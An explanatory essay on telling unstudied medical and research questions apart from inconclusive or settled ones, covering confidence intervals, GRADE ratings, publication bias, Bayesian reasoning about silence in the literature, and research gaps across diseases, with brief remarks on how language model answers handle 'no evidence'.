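# Telling unstudied questions apart from settled ones in language model answers

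## What separates an unstudied question from a settled one?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write text, including answers to questions. When people ask one whether a drug helps or whether a crop tolerates drought, it may answer that there is no evidence that it does. This can mean that good studies found no effect large enough to matter, that the studies were too weak to tell, or that nobody has run a study. A patient or a research funder has reason to act differently in each case, so it matters whether a model's answer distinguishes them. The distinction comes from medical statistics, where people debated it long before language models existed.

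### Three treatments with "no evidence of benefit"

Suppose doctors want to prevent heart attacks in a group of patients, 30% of whom would have one without treatment. Trials of treatment A enrolled 40,000 of these patients and gave a risk ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.03. A single trial of treatment B enrolled about 75 and gave a risk ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.80. Nobody has run a trial of treatment C. A writer could truthfully say of each treatment that there is no evidence of benefit.

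The risk ratio is the risk among treated patients divided by the risk among untreated ones. A value of 1.00 means that the two risks are equal, and 0.90 means that treatment goes with a 10% lower risk. The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. If researchers repeated an unbiased study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a risk ratio (RR) the usual calculation runs on logarithms:

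interval = exp(ln RR ± 1.96 × SE), where SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a and b are the numbers of patients who had a heart attack in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. In the trial of B, about 10 treated and 11 untreated patients had a heart attack, so the apparent 10% reduction is a difference of one patient. The standard error (SE) shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. A has more than 500 times as many patients as B, so its interval is about 23 times narrower on the logarithmic scale.

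Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on how large an effect would matter. Suppose the treatment is worth taking only if it cuts the risk by at least 10%, which in this group means 30 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients. The most favourable value in A's interval, 0.97, would mean only 9 fewer, so A's trials rule out a worthwhile benefit. B's interval runs from 165 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 to 240 more, so it rules out very little, and C has no interval. Even if a trial of B produced an estimate of exactly 1.00, it would need about 3,200 patients for its interval to exclude a 10% reduction.

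The same rule appears in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health care research. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting the review*, tell authors not to claim that a treatment has no effect unless the interval is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful difference in either direction. What counts as meaningful is a matter of judgement. If a 2% reduction (a risk ratio of 0.98) were worth having, A's trials would no longer settle the matter, because 0.97 is below that. How much a given risk ratio matters also depends on the starting risk. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of a risk ratio of 0.75, which lowers a risk of 80% to 60% but a risk of 20% only to 15%.

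A and B both produced a null result, meaning that neither showed a statistically significant effect. Because that label fits both equally well, it isn't enough to tell whether either question is settled.

### The states a question can be in

Two more invented treatments, D and E, complete the set.

| State of the question | What the studies show | Example | A fair short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
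| Settled, with an effect | Good studies, and an interval that excludes "no effect" | D: 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) | It works, by about this much |
| Settled, without a worthwhile effect | Good studies, and an interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter | A: 1.00 (0.97 to 1.03) | It makes little or no difference |
| Inconclusive | Too few studies, or studies too small or too flawed to decide | B: 0.90 (0.45 to 1.80) | People have tested it and cannot yet tell |
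| In conflict | Sizeable studies that point in different directions | E: one large trial at 0.80, another at 1.20 | Good studies disagree |
| Unstudied | Nothing | C | Nobody has tested it |

Conflicting evidence is also inconclusive, in that it leaves the question open. It has its own row because data from more patients would probably settle B, while E needs an explanation. Sometimes the explanation is that two questions were treated as one. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which benefits patients who have symptoms and a severe narrowing, and appears to harm those who have no symptoms and a slight one. Lumping the two groups together would make these separate answers look like a conflict.

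A question therefore has to name the patients, the comparison and the outcome before it can be called settled or unstudied. The same handbook chapter summarises nine trials of compression stockings on long flights, with 2,821 passengers, and both the answer and its certainty depend on the outcome. For blood clots in the deep veins that cause no symptoms, the risk ratio was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26), and the reviewers had high certainty in it. For clots in the surface veins it was 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13), which is compatible with a large benefit or a small harm. Only four of the nine trials supplied data on side effects for the summary. No passenger in any of the trials had a clot reach the lungs, so a risk ratio can't be calculated for that outcome. Still, if the trials checked properly, zero cases among 2,821 people puts the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 or lower.

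The amount of research on a question also doesn't show whether it is settled. TENS, a device that sends mild electric pulses through the skin to relieve pain, has been in mainstream use since the early 1970s. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* (Paley, Wittkopf and colleagues, 2021) collected 169 reviews of TENS. Of these, 69 leaned towards benefit, 13 leaned towards no benefit, and 87 were inconclusive. The problem was the size and quality of the trials. One overview from 2020 covered 51 trials with 2,895 participants in total, or about 57 per trial. Only three pooled analyses met the paper's own criterion for sufficient data, which in most cases was at least 500 pooled events, and all three found a benefit. It would therefore be misleading to say there is no evidence that TENS works, and plainly false to say that nobody has studied it.

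Classification schemes often have no separate place for C. The lowest class used by Paley and colleagues, "insufficient evidence", would include both a treatment with ten tiny trials and a treatment with none. Cochrane's card for the public, *Absence of evidence does not mean evidence of absence*, lists few studies, uncertain results and contradictory results as possible meanings of "no evidence", but not a complete lack of studies. Combining B and C may do little harm for a doctor choosing a treatment today, since both leave the choice open. For someone deciding what to study next, it hides the most useful fact, which is whether the question has been studied at all.

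### How reviewers find out

The standard way to establish the state of a medical question is a systematic review, in which reviewers search for all the research on the question by a stated method and weigh it together. They first publish a protocol, which fixes the question, the kinds of study they will accept and the databases they will search. They then run the search, screen the results, judge each study for bias and, where the studies are similar enough, pool their results in a meta-analysis. Under the Cochrane rules that Cumpston and colleagues set out, reviewers report the date of the last search, the number of records at each stage of screening, any studies still in progress and any outcomes for which they found no data.

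Those details let a reader judge coverage, meaning how much of the relevant material a source includes, but many reviews leave them out. Cumpston and colleagues cite a survey of 300 systematic reviews indexed in November 2020, in which at least 20% did not give the years their search covered. If such a review reports "no studies found", a reader can't tell which years that result applies to.

Once the studies are in hand, Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on a scale called GRADE, which runs through very low, low, moderate and high. Schünemann and colleagues explain the procedure. Each outcome gets its own rating. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high; evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatment by chance, usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

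- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ without explanation
- studies of somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

They can also add levels, for instance when an observational study finds a very large effect. A rough guide for imprecision is to consider marking down when the interval reaches below 0.75 or above 1.25. B's interval does both. This guide is looser than the 10% threshold above, since an interval from 0.80 to 1.20 would pass the guide but still leave a worthwhile benefit possible.

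Imprecision and bias need separate ratings because a bigger study reduces only imprecision. In an archived edition of its handbook, Cochrane describes bias as systematic error, meaning that the average answer would still be wrong if the same study were repeated many times. Badly run trials of A with forty thousand patients would give a narrow interval around an unreliable figure.

GRADE rates how far to trust an estimate, though people easily misread it as a scale of how well treatments work. Sound trials of A would give high-certainty evidence of little or no effect. The evidence on B would probably be rated low or very low certainty, but even a very low rating means that someone has studied the question. C would get no rating, because there is no estimate to rate.

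An empty review, the Cochrane editors' term for a review whose search found no eligible study, is the nearest thing to a documented unstudied question. Authors find these reviews hard to write. In a list of common errors, the Cochrane senior editor Toby Lasserson notes that they tend to give too much prominence to studies that failed the entry criteria, or to stretch good results from other reviews. The remedy is to stress the lack of evidence and mention any studies under way. Readers also need to check the entry criteria, because if a review accepted only randomised trials, there may still be observational studies of the same treatment.

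### Studied, but not by anyone the answerer knows of

All five states describe the research itself, but the answerer may not know all of that research. If someone has tested treatment C in a trial that the answerer never came across, the question looks exactly like an unstudied one to the answerer.

*Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of liquorice-derived compounds for patients on cancer immunotherapy, sorts its negative statements into three grades. The first, "not identified by our search", is the only negative claim that a search can support. The second, "not reported in an identified study", is about a particular publication, and a reader can check it by opening that publication. The third, "testable but not yet tested", means that nobody has made the measurement, though it could be made in principle. Statements of the first grade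 carry a date, so a paper published before 24 September 2026 that reports the missing measurement would prove one wrong.

Language models answer in two ways, and the three grades apply differently to each. In a closed-book answer, the model works from memory. Training has adjusted its internal numbers until it predicts text well, but it has no documents to consult afterwards and no date of last search. If it then writes that no studies of C exist, the claim isn't based on a search, so it doesn't meet even the weakest grade. There may really be no studies, but the training data may also have included two obscure papers that had little effect on the model, or a trial may have been published after the training data ended.

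To produce a retrieval answer, software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes. The answer can then accurately include the statement "this search found no trials". Whether it can support a broader claim depends on the search's coverage, since the database may omit the journal, or the query may use a different name for the drug than the paper does. How much finding no trials should change anyone's belief about the treatment also depends on how likely a study was to have appeared if there had been something to find.

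### People blur the line too

Models learn from what people write, and people have long mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. The standard warning is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note in the *BMJ* by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference, a term that Iain Chalmers had proposed to outlaw in the same journal ten years earlier. One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections to stop bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

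The mistake can be harmful. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, showed a significant effect, although the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the run of non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized the value of streptokinase. They suggest that someone who hears there is no evidence that one thing causes another should first ask whether there is any information at all and, if there is, look for the size of the association and its confidence interval. The first step separates C from A and B, and the second separates A from B.

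Reviewers have improved since then. Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of 'no difference' or 'no effect'*, found flat statements of that kind in 7.8% of Cochrane review abstracts from 2017, down from 21.3% in an earlier survey of abstracts from 2001 and 2002. Some of the drop may come from stricter counting. The 2020 survey also looked for only two phrasings, but came across 71 others that most of a panel of six experienced colleagues judged unacceptable. Reviewers make the opposite error too. *Beyond statistical significance*, a study of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, found 139 cases in which authors stressed a difference that was not significant, about a quarter of the time without admitting any uncertainty.

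The habit of reporting a non-significant result as no effect looks stronger outside medicine. In *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023) examined 283 articles that made a negative claim based on a non-significant test. Sixty-three abstracts included an interpretation of what the result meant for the animals in general. Of these interpretations, 18 (29%) were claims of no effect and the other 45 were hedged. Plain reports of results were worded as "no effect" much more often, in 174 of 278 cases in the abstracts and 37 of 44 in the titles. Farrar and colleagues allow that some of this is shorthand, since a specialist may read "no difference" as "no significant difference". But of 119 results correctly described as non-significant in the body of the article, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract, which is the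 part most likely to reach someone who never opens the article.

Experts disagree about whether "no evidence of an effect" is cautious wording. Cochrane's guidance treats it as cautious and distinguishes it from "evidence of no effect", but the coders in the animal study classified "there was no evidence of an effect" as a claim of no effect.

Readers often misjudge what a review found even when the summary is sound. Alderdice, McNeill and colleagues (2016), in *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, gave 813 midwifery students in the UK and Ireland summaries of two Cochrane reviews, one with a clear finding on midwife-led care and one with an uncertain finding on diuretics to prevent pre-eclampsia. For each review, the students picked one of six statements, from "clearly beneficial" through "insufficient evidence to comment" to "I do not understand the results".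 An expert panel had chosen the correct statement beforehand, and 503 students (62%) picked it for the clear review and 333 (41%) for the uncertain one. Including the review's conclusions in the summary helped modestly with the uncertain review, where 45% of students answered correctly with them and 37% without.

There was only one review of each kind, so the topics could explain part of the gap. Midwife-led care was a high-profile subject, and students who had already heard the result did better on it. Midwives are not the only group to score low, though. Alderdice and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 30% of medical students and hospital practitioners drew the right conclusion from Cochrane abstracts with the concluding section removed. The figure fell to 25% where the evidence was limited. These figures are a useful comparison for models given similar medical reviews, but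 neither set of scores shows whether people can tell B from C. The midwives' six statements included one for insufficient evidence and none for a treatment that nobody had tested.

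## When does silence in the literature count as evidence of no effect?

Suppose a doctor thinks treatment C has a 30% chance of working, then searches for studies of it and finds none of any kind. Two well-known rules conflict on whether the estimate should change. One is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, so the estimate stays at 30%. The other comes from probability theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky states it in a passage quoted on Econlib: absence of evidence is always evidence of absence, though it may be very weak.

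The second rule holds because the probability of H before anyone looks is a weighted average of its probabilities after seeing E and after not seeing E. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it. The rule applies only if E favours H. A published trial showing that C works would favour the hypothesis that C works, but the mere existence of a published study of C might not, since the study could have found no effect. Whether complete silence counts against C therefore depends on how studies come to be run and published.

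### Working out the odds

A simple model allows at most one study of each question and uses five quantities:

- s, the chance that anyone tested C, taken for now to be the same whether or not C works
- p, the chance that a test detects the effect if it is real
- a, the chance that a test reports an effect when there is none
- r1, the chance that a positive result gets published
- r0, the chance that a null result gets published

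If C works, a test can lead to a published study in two ways. It can detect the effect and reach print as a positive result, with probability p × r1, or it can miss the effect and reach print as a null result, with probability (1 − p) × r0. If C doesn't work, the same two routes have probabilities a × r1 and (1 − a) × r0. Multiplying by s and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of silence in each case, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

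LR = [1 − s(p r1 + (1 − p) r0)] / [1 − s(a r1 + (1 − a) r0)]

A ratio below 1 means that silence counts against C. To update the 30% prior, the doctor converts it to odds of 3 to 7, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

As an illustration, suppose a test of C has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect (p = 0.9) and a 5% chance of a false positive (a = 0.05), and that positive results are published 90% of the time (r1 = 0.9) and null results 30% of the time (r0 = 0.3). A test then leads to a published study 84% of the time if C works and 33% of the time if it doesn't. In a crowded field, where there is a 95% chance that someone has tested C (s = 0.95), the ratio of the probability of silence if C works to the probability of silence if it doesn't is 0.202/0.6865, or about 0.29. Silence then lowers the chance that C works from 30% to about 11%. In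 a neglected field, where s = 0.05, the ratio is 0.958/0.9835, or about 0.97, and the chance falls only to 29%.

In the crowded field, there is now about a 91% chance that somebody tested C and published nothing, in which case C has only a 9% chance of working. If nobody tested it, its chance of working is still 30%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the 11%. The doctor's belief falls because silence in a crowded field suggests an unpublished null result, which means C has probably been studied already.

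The top of the fraction minus the bottom is −s(p − a)(r1 − r0), which confirms this. If null results are published as often as positive ones (r1 = r0), the difference is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, however many researchers work in the field. Under the model's assumptions, then, total silence is evidence against an effect only because null results are published less often.

### Publication bias and published null results

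Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured it for antidepressants by comparing 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator, the FDA, with the journal literature. Of the 38 trials the FDA had judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, only 14 were. That makes r1 about 0.97 and r0 about 0.39, which would put the doctor in the crowded field at 8% instead of 11%. However, 11 of the 14 published unfavourable trials were presented in a way that conveyed a positive outcome, which violates the model's assumption that a null result stays recognisable as one.

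Readers can face the same imbalance even when every result has been published. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a comment on the claim that a retrovirus called XMRV was linked to prostate cancer and chronic fatigue syndrome, notes that positive findings often appear in high-profile journals while negative ones go to specialist journals. Someone who reads only the high-profile journals will therefore see more of the positive results than of the negative ones. So r1 and r0 have to include both the chance that a journal publishes a study and the chance that the reader finds it. If a search found only half of all published studies, positive and null alike, the inference in the crowded field would be weaker, because the ratio would rise from 0.29 to 0.71 and the chance that C works would fall only to 23%.

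The motives of whoever might have spoken matter too. Madsen and Yousefi model what people infer when someone fails to deny an unflattering claim, and suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between the source's motives. A company that has tested its own drug has reason to announce a success and little reason to announce a failure, so its silence is stronger evidence against the drug than silence from a university group that publishes everything.

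A published null result is a different kind of evidence. Its likelihood ratio is

s(1 − p) r0 / s(1 − a) r0 = (1 − p)/(1 − a)

and both s and r0 cancel. Nobody needs to guess how many researchers were interested in C or how many manuscripts stayed in drawers, because one of them is on the table. With p = 0.9 the ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11.

| What the search finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that C works (30% before) |
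|---|---|---|
| No study, s = 0.95 | 0.29 | 11% |
| No study, s = 0.50 | 0.69 | 23% |
| No study, s = 0.05 | 0.97 | 29% |
| One null result from a strong test, p = 0.9 | 0.11 | 4% |
| One null result from a weak test, p = 0.1 | 0.95 | 29% |
| One positive result, p = 0.9 | 18 | 89% |

A null result from a weak test is about as informative as silence in a neglected field. In the octreotide trial that Altman and Bland criticised, the chance of detecting a real effect (p) was only 5%. If the false-positive rate (a) was also 5%, as is conventional, the ratio is 1 and the null result was no evidence at all. By contrast, the XMRV comment, *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, praises a paper on chronic fatigue syndrome that tested properly blinded samples. The paper's title refers only to "absence of evidence" of the virus, but the comment calls the result "firm evidence of absence".

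The table also shows why "no study has shown that C works" is a poor summary. Suppose journals published all results at the same rate, with r1 and r0 both at 0.9 and s at 0.95. Someone who learns only that there is no positive study should put the chance that C works at about 9%, and Yudkowsky's rule holds. But the 9% is an average over two situations. The chance is 4% if the literature contains a null result, and still 30% if it contains nothing.

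### Sober and Strevens on missing fossils

Philosophers have argued about absent evidence mostly with other examples. Elliott Sober's 2009 paper uses the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures once lived, and finding a fossil of one would support common ancestry. Sober compares likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. If finding the fossil favours common ancestry, failing to find it must favour separate ancestry at least slightly, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as claiming that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence.

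Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts the arithmetic but proposes another reading, in which absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Everyone agrees that the expedition will find no fossil of the intermediate creature if it never existed. But the chance of finding none if it did exist depends on where the animal lived, how it died, whether its bones fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists will disagree about all of these. They can agree that finding no fossil counts against the creature's existence without agreeing on how much. Strevens argues that agreeing only on the direction is worthless, because nobody could then say whether the creature probably never existed or whether people haven't looked nearly hard enough.

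Strevens splits the chance of finding a fossil into the chances that the form existed, that a specimen fossilised and that the expedition discovered it. The last two are roughly the same whether or not the species share an ancestor, so they cancel when a fossil is found, as s and r0 did in the ratio for a published null result. They don't cancel when the expedition finds nothing. For treatment C, the disputed quantity is s. If two doctors agree on every other number but one puts s at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, the same empty search will leave the first with an 11% chance that C has an effect and the second with 29%.

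Strevens also sets aside two cases at the start, an expedition that has not reported back and one whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. He takes neither to be evidence about the creature. An unstudied question is like the broken truck, because no one has looked. But a literature search that finds nothing can't distinguish this from a case where researchers looked, found no effect and didn't publish.

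Taken strictly, Strevens's reading implies that a fruitless search is scientific evidence against a thing's existence only if it covered the whole space. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and allows that it may go a little too far. It seems too strong for medicine, where public records sometimes come close to settling the value of s. If a public register lists a completed trial of C and no results have appeared, doctors need not argue about whether anyone tested it. For an obscure compound with no register to consult, Strevens's worry applies in full, and a figure such as 11% means little unless it is reported with the assumed value of s.

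### "I would have heard about it by now"

Logic textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, as in "nobody has shown that ghosts don't exist, so they do." The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn, in work from 2004 onwards, treated such arguments as ordinary probabilistic reasoning whose strength varies. For example, the argument that a drug is safe because tests found no toxic effects is good after fifty tests and weaker after only one, and the people in their experiments judged accordingly. They also distinguish a source that reports a negative, such as a published null result, from a source that reports nothing, as when the literature is silent. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) extends the Bayesian approach from missing observations to missing arguments, and gives conditions under which the lack of a good argument for a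 claim is an argument against it.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew, who wrote about the argument from silence in 2014, is more suspicious of the practice. Historians use this argument when they infer that an event did not happen because a writer of the time does not mention it. McGrew also analyses it with likelihoods, and finds its weak point in the assumption that the writer would have mentioned the event. Writers leave out astonishing things, as Pliny the Younger did when he described the eruption of Vesuvius in two letters without naming Pompeii or Herculaneum among the places it destroyed. For us to have a record, the writer must have known of the event and chosen to record it, and the record must have survived. Even if each step is 80% likely, the chance of all three is only 51%. Similarly, we learn of an effect from the literature only if someone has tested for it and published the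 result, and we have found the study.

Sanford Goldberg, who works on how people depend on one another for knowledge, starts from cases where the inference plainly works. His subject is the thought that gives *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) its title. A woman in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses it, because the newspapers would have reported it. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, uses this example to set out Goldberg's coverage condition, which has five parts:

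- Some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
- That source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The listener has met no such report.
- The listener would have come across a report if there had been one.

In the model, the first part corresponds to s, the second to p and r1, and the third to how much of the published record a search finds. The third is easy to forget. In April 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from catching it again. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that this could mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and not found it, or that they had not looked yet.

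Goldberg counts a true belief as knowledge when the five parts hold, barring certain kinds of luck. For the belief to be justified, the listener must also be sensitive to whether the community's ways of gathering and spreading news are reliable on that subject. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg gives an example of this reasoning failing. A friend denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades because he thought he would have heard about it, but the news had hardly covered it.

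Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, draw the boldest conclusion from this account. If a person would nearly always have evidence for a claim when it is true, and hardly ever otherwise, then lacking enough evidence to justify believing the claim justifies denying it. Medical research rarely has such good coverage. On the numbers above, a treatment that works has a published positive result 77% of the time in the crowded field and 4% of the time in the neglected one.

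Goldberg's coverage condition considers only what would happen if the claim were true, and it is used to judge whether a belief is knowledge. The Bayesians' likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence counts for or against the claim, so it also requires the chance of silence if the claim is false. Leaving out that chance does no harm with news, because no newspaper runs a story every day that Canada has not declared war, so r0 is in effect zero. Medical journals do print null results, so a doctor who reasons "if C worked, I would have heard" has to add "and if it didn't, I might well have heard that too". The better journals become at printing null results, the less a complete silence is evidence about whether the treatment works, and the more it suggests that nobody has tested it.

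Others treat silence more as a reason to stop arguing than as a source of knowledge. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, presents Goldberg's account as a special case of Douglas Walton's, in which the norms of a dialogue determine when the parties may close a question. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are sound even when the claim, if true, might not have become known. An acquittal for lack of proof seems to be an example, because the verdict depends on who carries the burden of proof. A funder deciding whether C deserves a trial can't use that reasoning, because an unproven treatment may still work.

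### When researchers pick the questions they expect to succeed

The model used the same s whether or not C works. But researchers choose questions by running pilot studies and talking to colleagues, and they avoid projects that look hopeless. If their guesses are better than chance, they test a larger share of the treatments that work, so we need separate values, s1 for treatments that work and s0 for those that don't.

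Suppose s1 is 0.6 and s0 is 0.4. With the publication rates used above, the ratio for silence is 0.57 and the chance that C works falls to 20%, compared with 23% when s1 and s0 are both 0.5. The change is larger when the publication rates are equal. With r1 and r0 both at 0.9, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.72 and the chance falls to 24%. Silence can therefore count against a treatment even without publication bias, because informed people have passed it over.

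This works only if the researchers' choices rest on something the doctor doesn't know, such as a failed pilot study. If they avoid C because its chemistry looks unpromising, and the doctor set the prior at 30% with the same chemistry in mind, treating their avoidance as further evidence would count the chemistry twice.

A principle in Levy's *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026) comes close to a defence of trusting such choices. Levy adapts Goldberg's conditional to objections that experts have left unanswered: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. Levy argues that a layperson may rely on this if experts are reliable at spotting objections worth answering and at changing their minds, and if news of the change would spread. The equivalent for treatments would be that if C were promising, someone would have tested it by now.

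Levy limits the principle in ways that make it hard to apply to an obscure treatment. He holds that laypeople can rely on coverage for the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy, but not for fine details or esoteric topics. For example, they can't dismiss a video that moves the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini from about 1600 BCE to 2500 BCE just because the news would have spread. He also concedes that someone who uses the principle to dismiss a good objection to bad science may not be able to tell by introspection that they are in a worse position than someone who uses it correctly. A good idea for a treatment can also go untested for much longer than a good objection goes unanswered, because a trial takes money, patients and years, while a reply may take only a paragraph.

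Selection can also make effective treatments less likely to be tested. Doctors seldom run randomised trials of treatments whose benefit is obvious, such as setting a broken leg. If s1 were 0.2 and s0 were 0.6, with the original publication rates, the ratio would be 1.04, and finding no trial would be very slight evidence that the treatment works.

Other influences on s have little to do with whether a claim is true. Bayruns García imagines a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit who rejects a colleague's report that police stop black drivers without cause, because the *Detroit Free Press* would have covered it. The report is true, but prejudice makes newspapers less likely to uncover such facts, and the structure of an unjust society makes them less likely to reach people who don't already know them. Researchers may likewise do little work on a disease of poor patients or a crop grown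 in few countries, however promising the idea. In such fields s is low whether or not the treatment works, so the doctor's estimate should stay close to 30% after a search finds nothing.

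## Which diseases and crops have been studied little, and why?

How much a doctor should change their mind after a search finds nothing depends on s, the chance that anyone tested the treatment. Nobody publishes s for a disease or a crop, but researchers do compare the number of papers and the amount of research funding with the harm a disease does or the number of people a crop feeds. These comparisons show roughly, though indirectly, where s is low.

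### Research and the burden of disease

The usual unit of harm is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost. For each disease,

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The first term is the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person could still have expected to live, according to a reference life table. The second is the number of people living with the disease in a given year multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). If a disease kills 100 people with 40 years ahead of them in one year, and 10,000 others live with it at a weight of 0.2, it causes 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000 DALYs that year.

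*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compared 134 diseases by their burden in 2010, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and the number of papers about them from 2010 to 2014. The 34 diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, accounted for 13% of the world's DALYs and 34% of the papers. The 24 diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, accounted for 14% of the DALYs and 4% of the papers. Dividing each group's share of papers by its share of DALYs gives 2.6 for the first group and 0.29 for the second. The first ratio is about nine times the second using these rounded figures, and about ten times in the paper.

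That gap measures how well research matches need. The number of papers on each disease matters more for judging what silence means, because a rare disease can have few DALYs and still raise as many questions as a common one. By that measure the gap shrinks to about sixfold, since diseases in the first group average 1% of all papers each and those in the second about 0.17%.

An earlier study, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014), found that the global burden of disease explained none of the distribution of health research. For randomised trials, greater need was associated with fewer studies.

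The largest count so far, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to help match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to 16 broad categories of disease. Cancers and neurological disorders had more than their share of research, while heart disease, respiratory infections and the disorders of mothers and newborns had less. The overall mismatch between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious disease declined in poorer regions, while the distribution of research hardly changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held the research shares at their 1999 values and let only the burden change, the mismatch fell just as far.

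Research can shift quickly in a crisis, though. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8% of the world's DALYs and were the subject of 3% of the papers, a ratio of about 0.4. By 2021, when the category also included COVID-19, it caused 16% of DALYs and was the subject of 12 to 14% of papers, raising the ratio to about 0.8. The category is too broad to show whether research on tuberculosis itself increased.

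### Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis

A comparison of research funding for two inherited diseases in the United States shows how much the choice of measure matters. Sickle cell disease deforms red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain, and most American patients are Black. Cystic fibrosis clogs the lungs with thick mucus, and most patients are white. In *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research*, Farooq, Mogayzel and colleagues (2020) collected spending data for 2008 to 2017 from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and from charities' tax returns. They divided spending by the number of patients because disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are hard to calculate for chronic genetic diseases.

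NIH spent an average of $76.3 million a year on sickle cell disease and the charities spent $9.1 million, a total of about $950 for each of 90,000 patients. For cystic fibrosis, NIH spent $84.2 million and the charities $231 million, or about $10,500 for each of 30,000 patients. Spending per patient was 11 times as high for cystic fibrosis, or 3.3 times as high counting only NIH money. Farooq and colleagues report a mean of $812 in NIH money per sickle cell patient, but their yearly figures average $848. The charity figures are total spending, so some of that money paid for things other than research.

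| Yearly average | Sickle cell disease | Cystic fibrosis | Cystic fibrosis ÷ sickle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and charity money per patient | $950 | $10,500 | 11 |
| NIH money per patient | $848 | $2,807 | 3.3 |
| Papers, 2008–2018 | 926 | 1,594 | 1.7 |
| US trials, 2008–2018 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 1.15 |

By the last row the two diseases are nearly level, and the difference in trials was not statistically significant. To see what this does to s, suppose that trials fall on questions at random, with an average of m trials per question. The chance that a given question has at least one trial is then

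s = 1 − e^(−m)

If half of all sickle cell questions had a trial, m, the average number of trials per question, would be 0.69. If cystic fibrosis had the same number of questions and 15% more trials, s, the share of questions with at least one trial, would be 0.55. Using the publication rates from the earlier example, a doctor who began with a 30% belief in a treatment and found no published trials would end at 23% for sickle cell disease and 22% for cystic fibrosis. If trials had risen in proportion to funding, s for cystic fibrosis would be above 0.99 and the doctor's belief would fall to 9%. Someone who used the funding gap to judge how much a lack of published trials means would therefore be badly wrong about these two diseases.

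Company-funded trials cluster around particular drugs, so real trials are not distributed at random. Companies paid for 172 of the cystic fibrosis trials and 75 of the sickle cell trials. Between 2008 and 2018, US regulators approved four new drugs for cystic fibrosis and one for sickle cell disease. The comparison also excludes other countries, where millions of people have sickle cell disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

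### Diseases with almost no money

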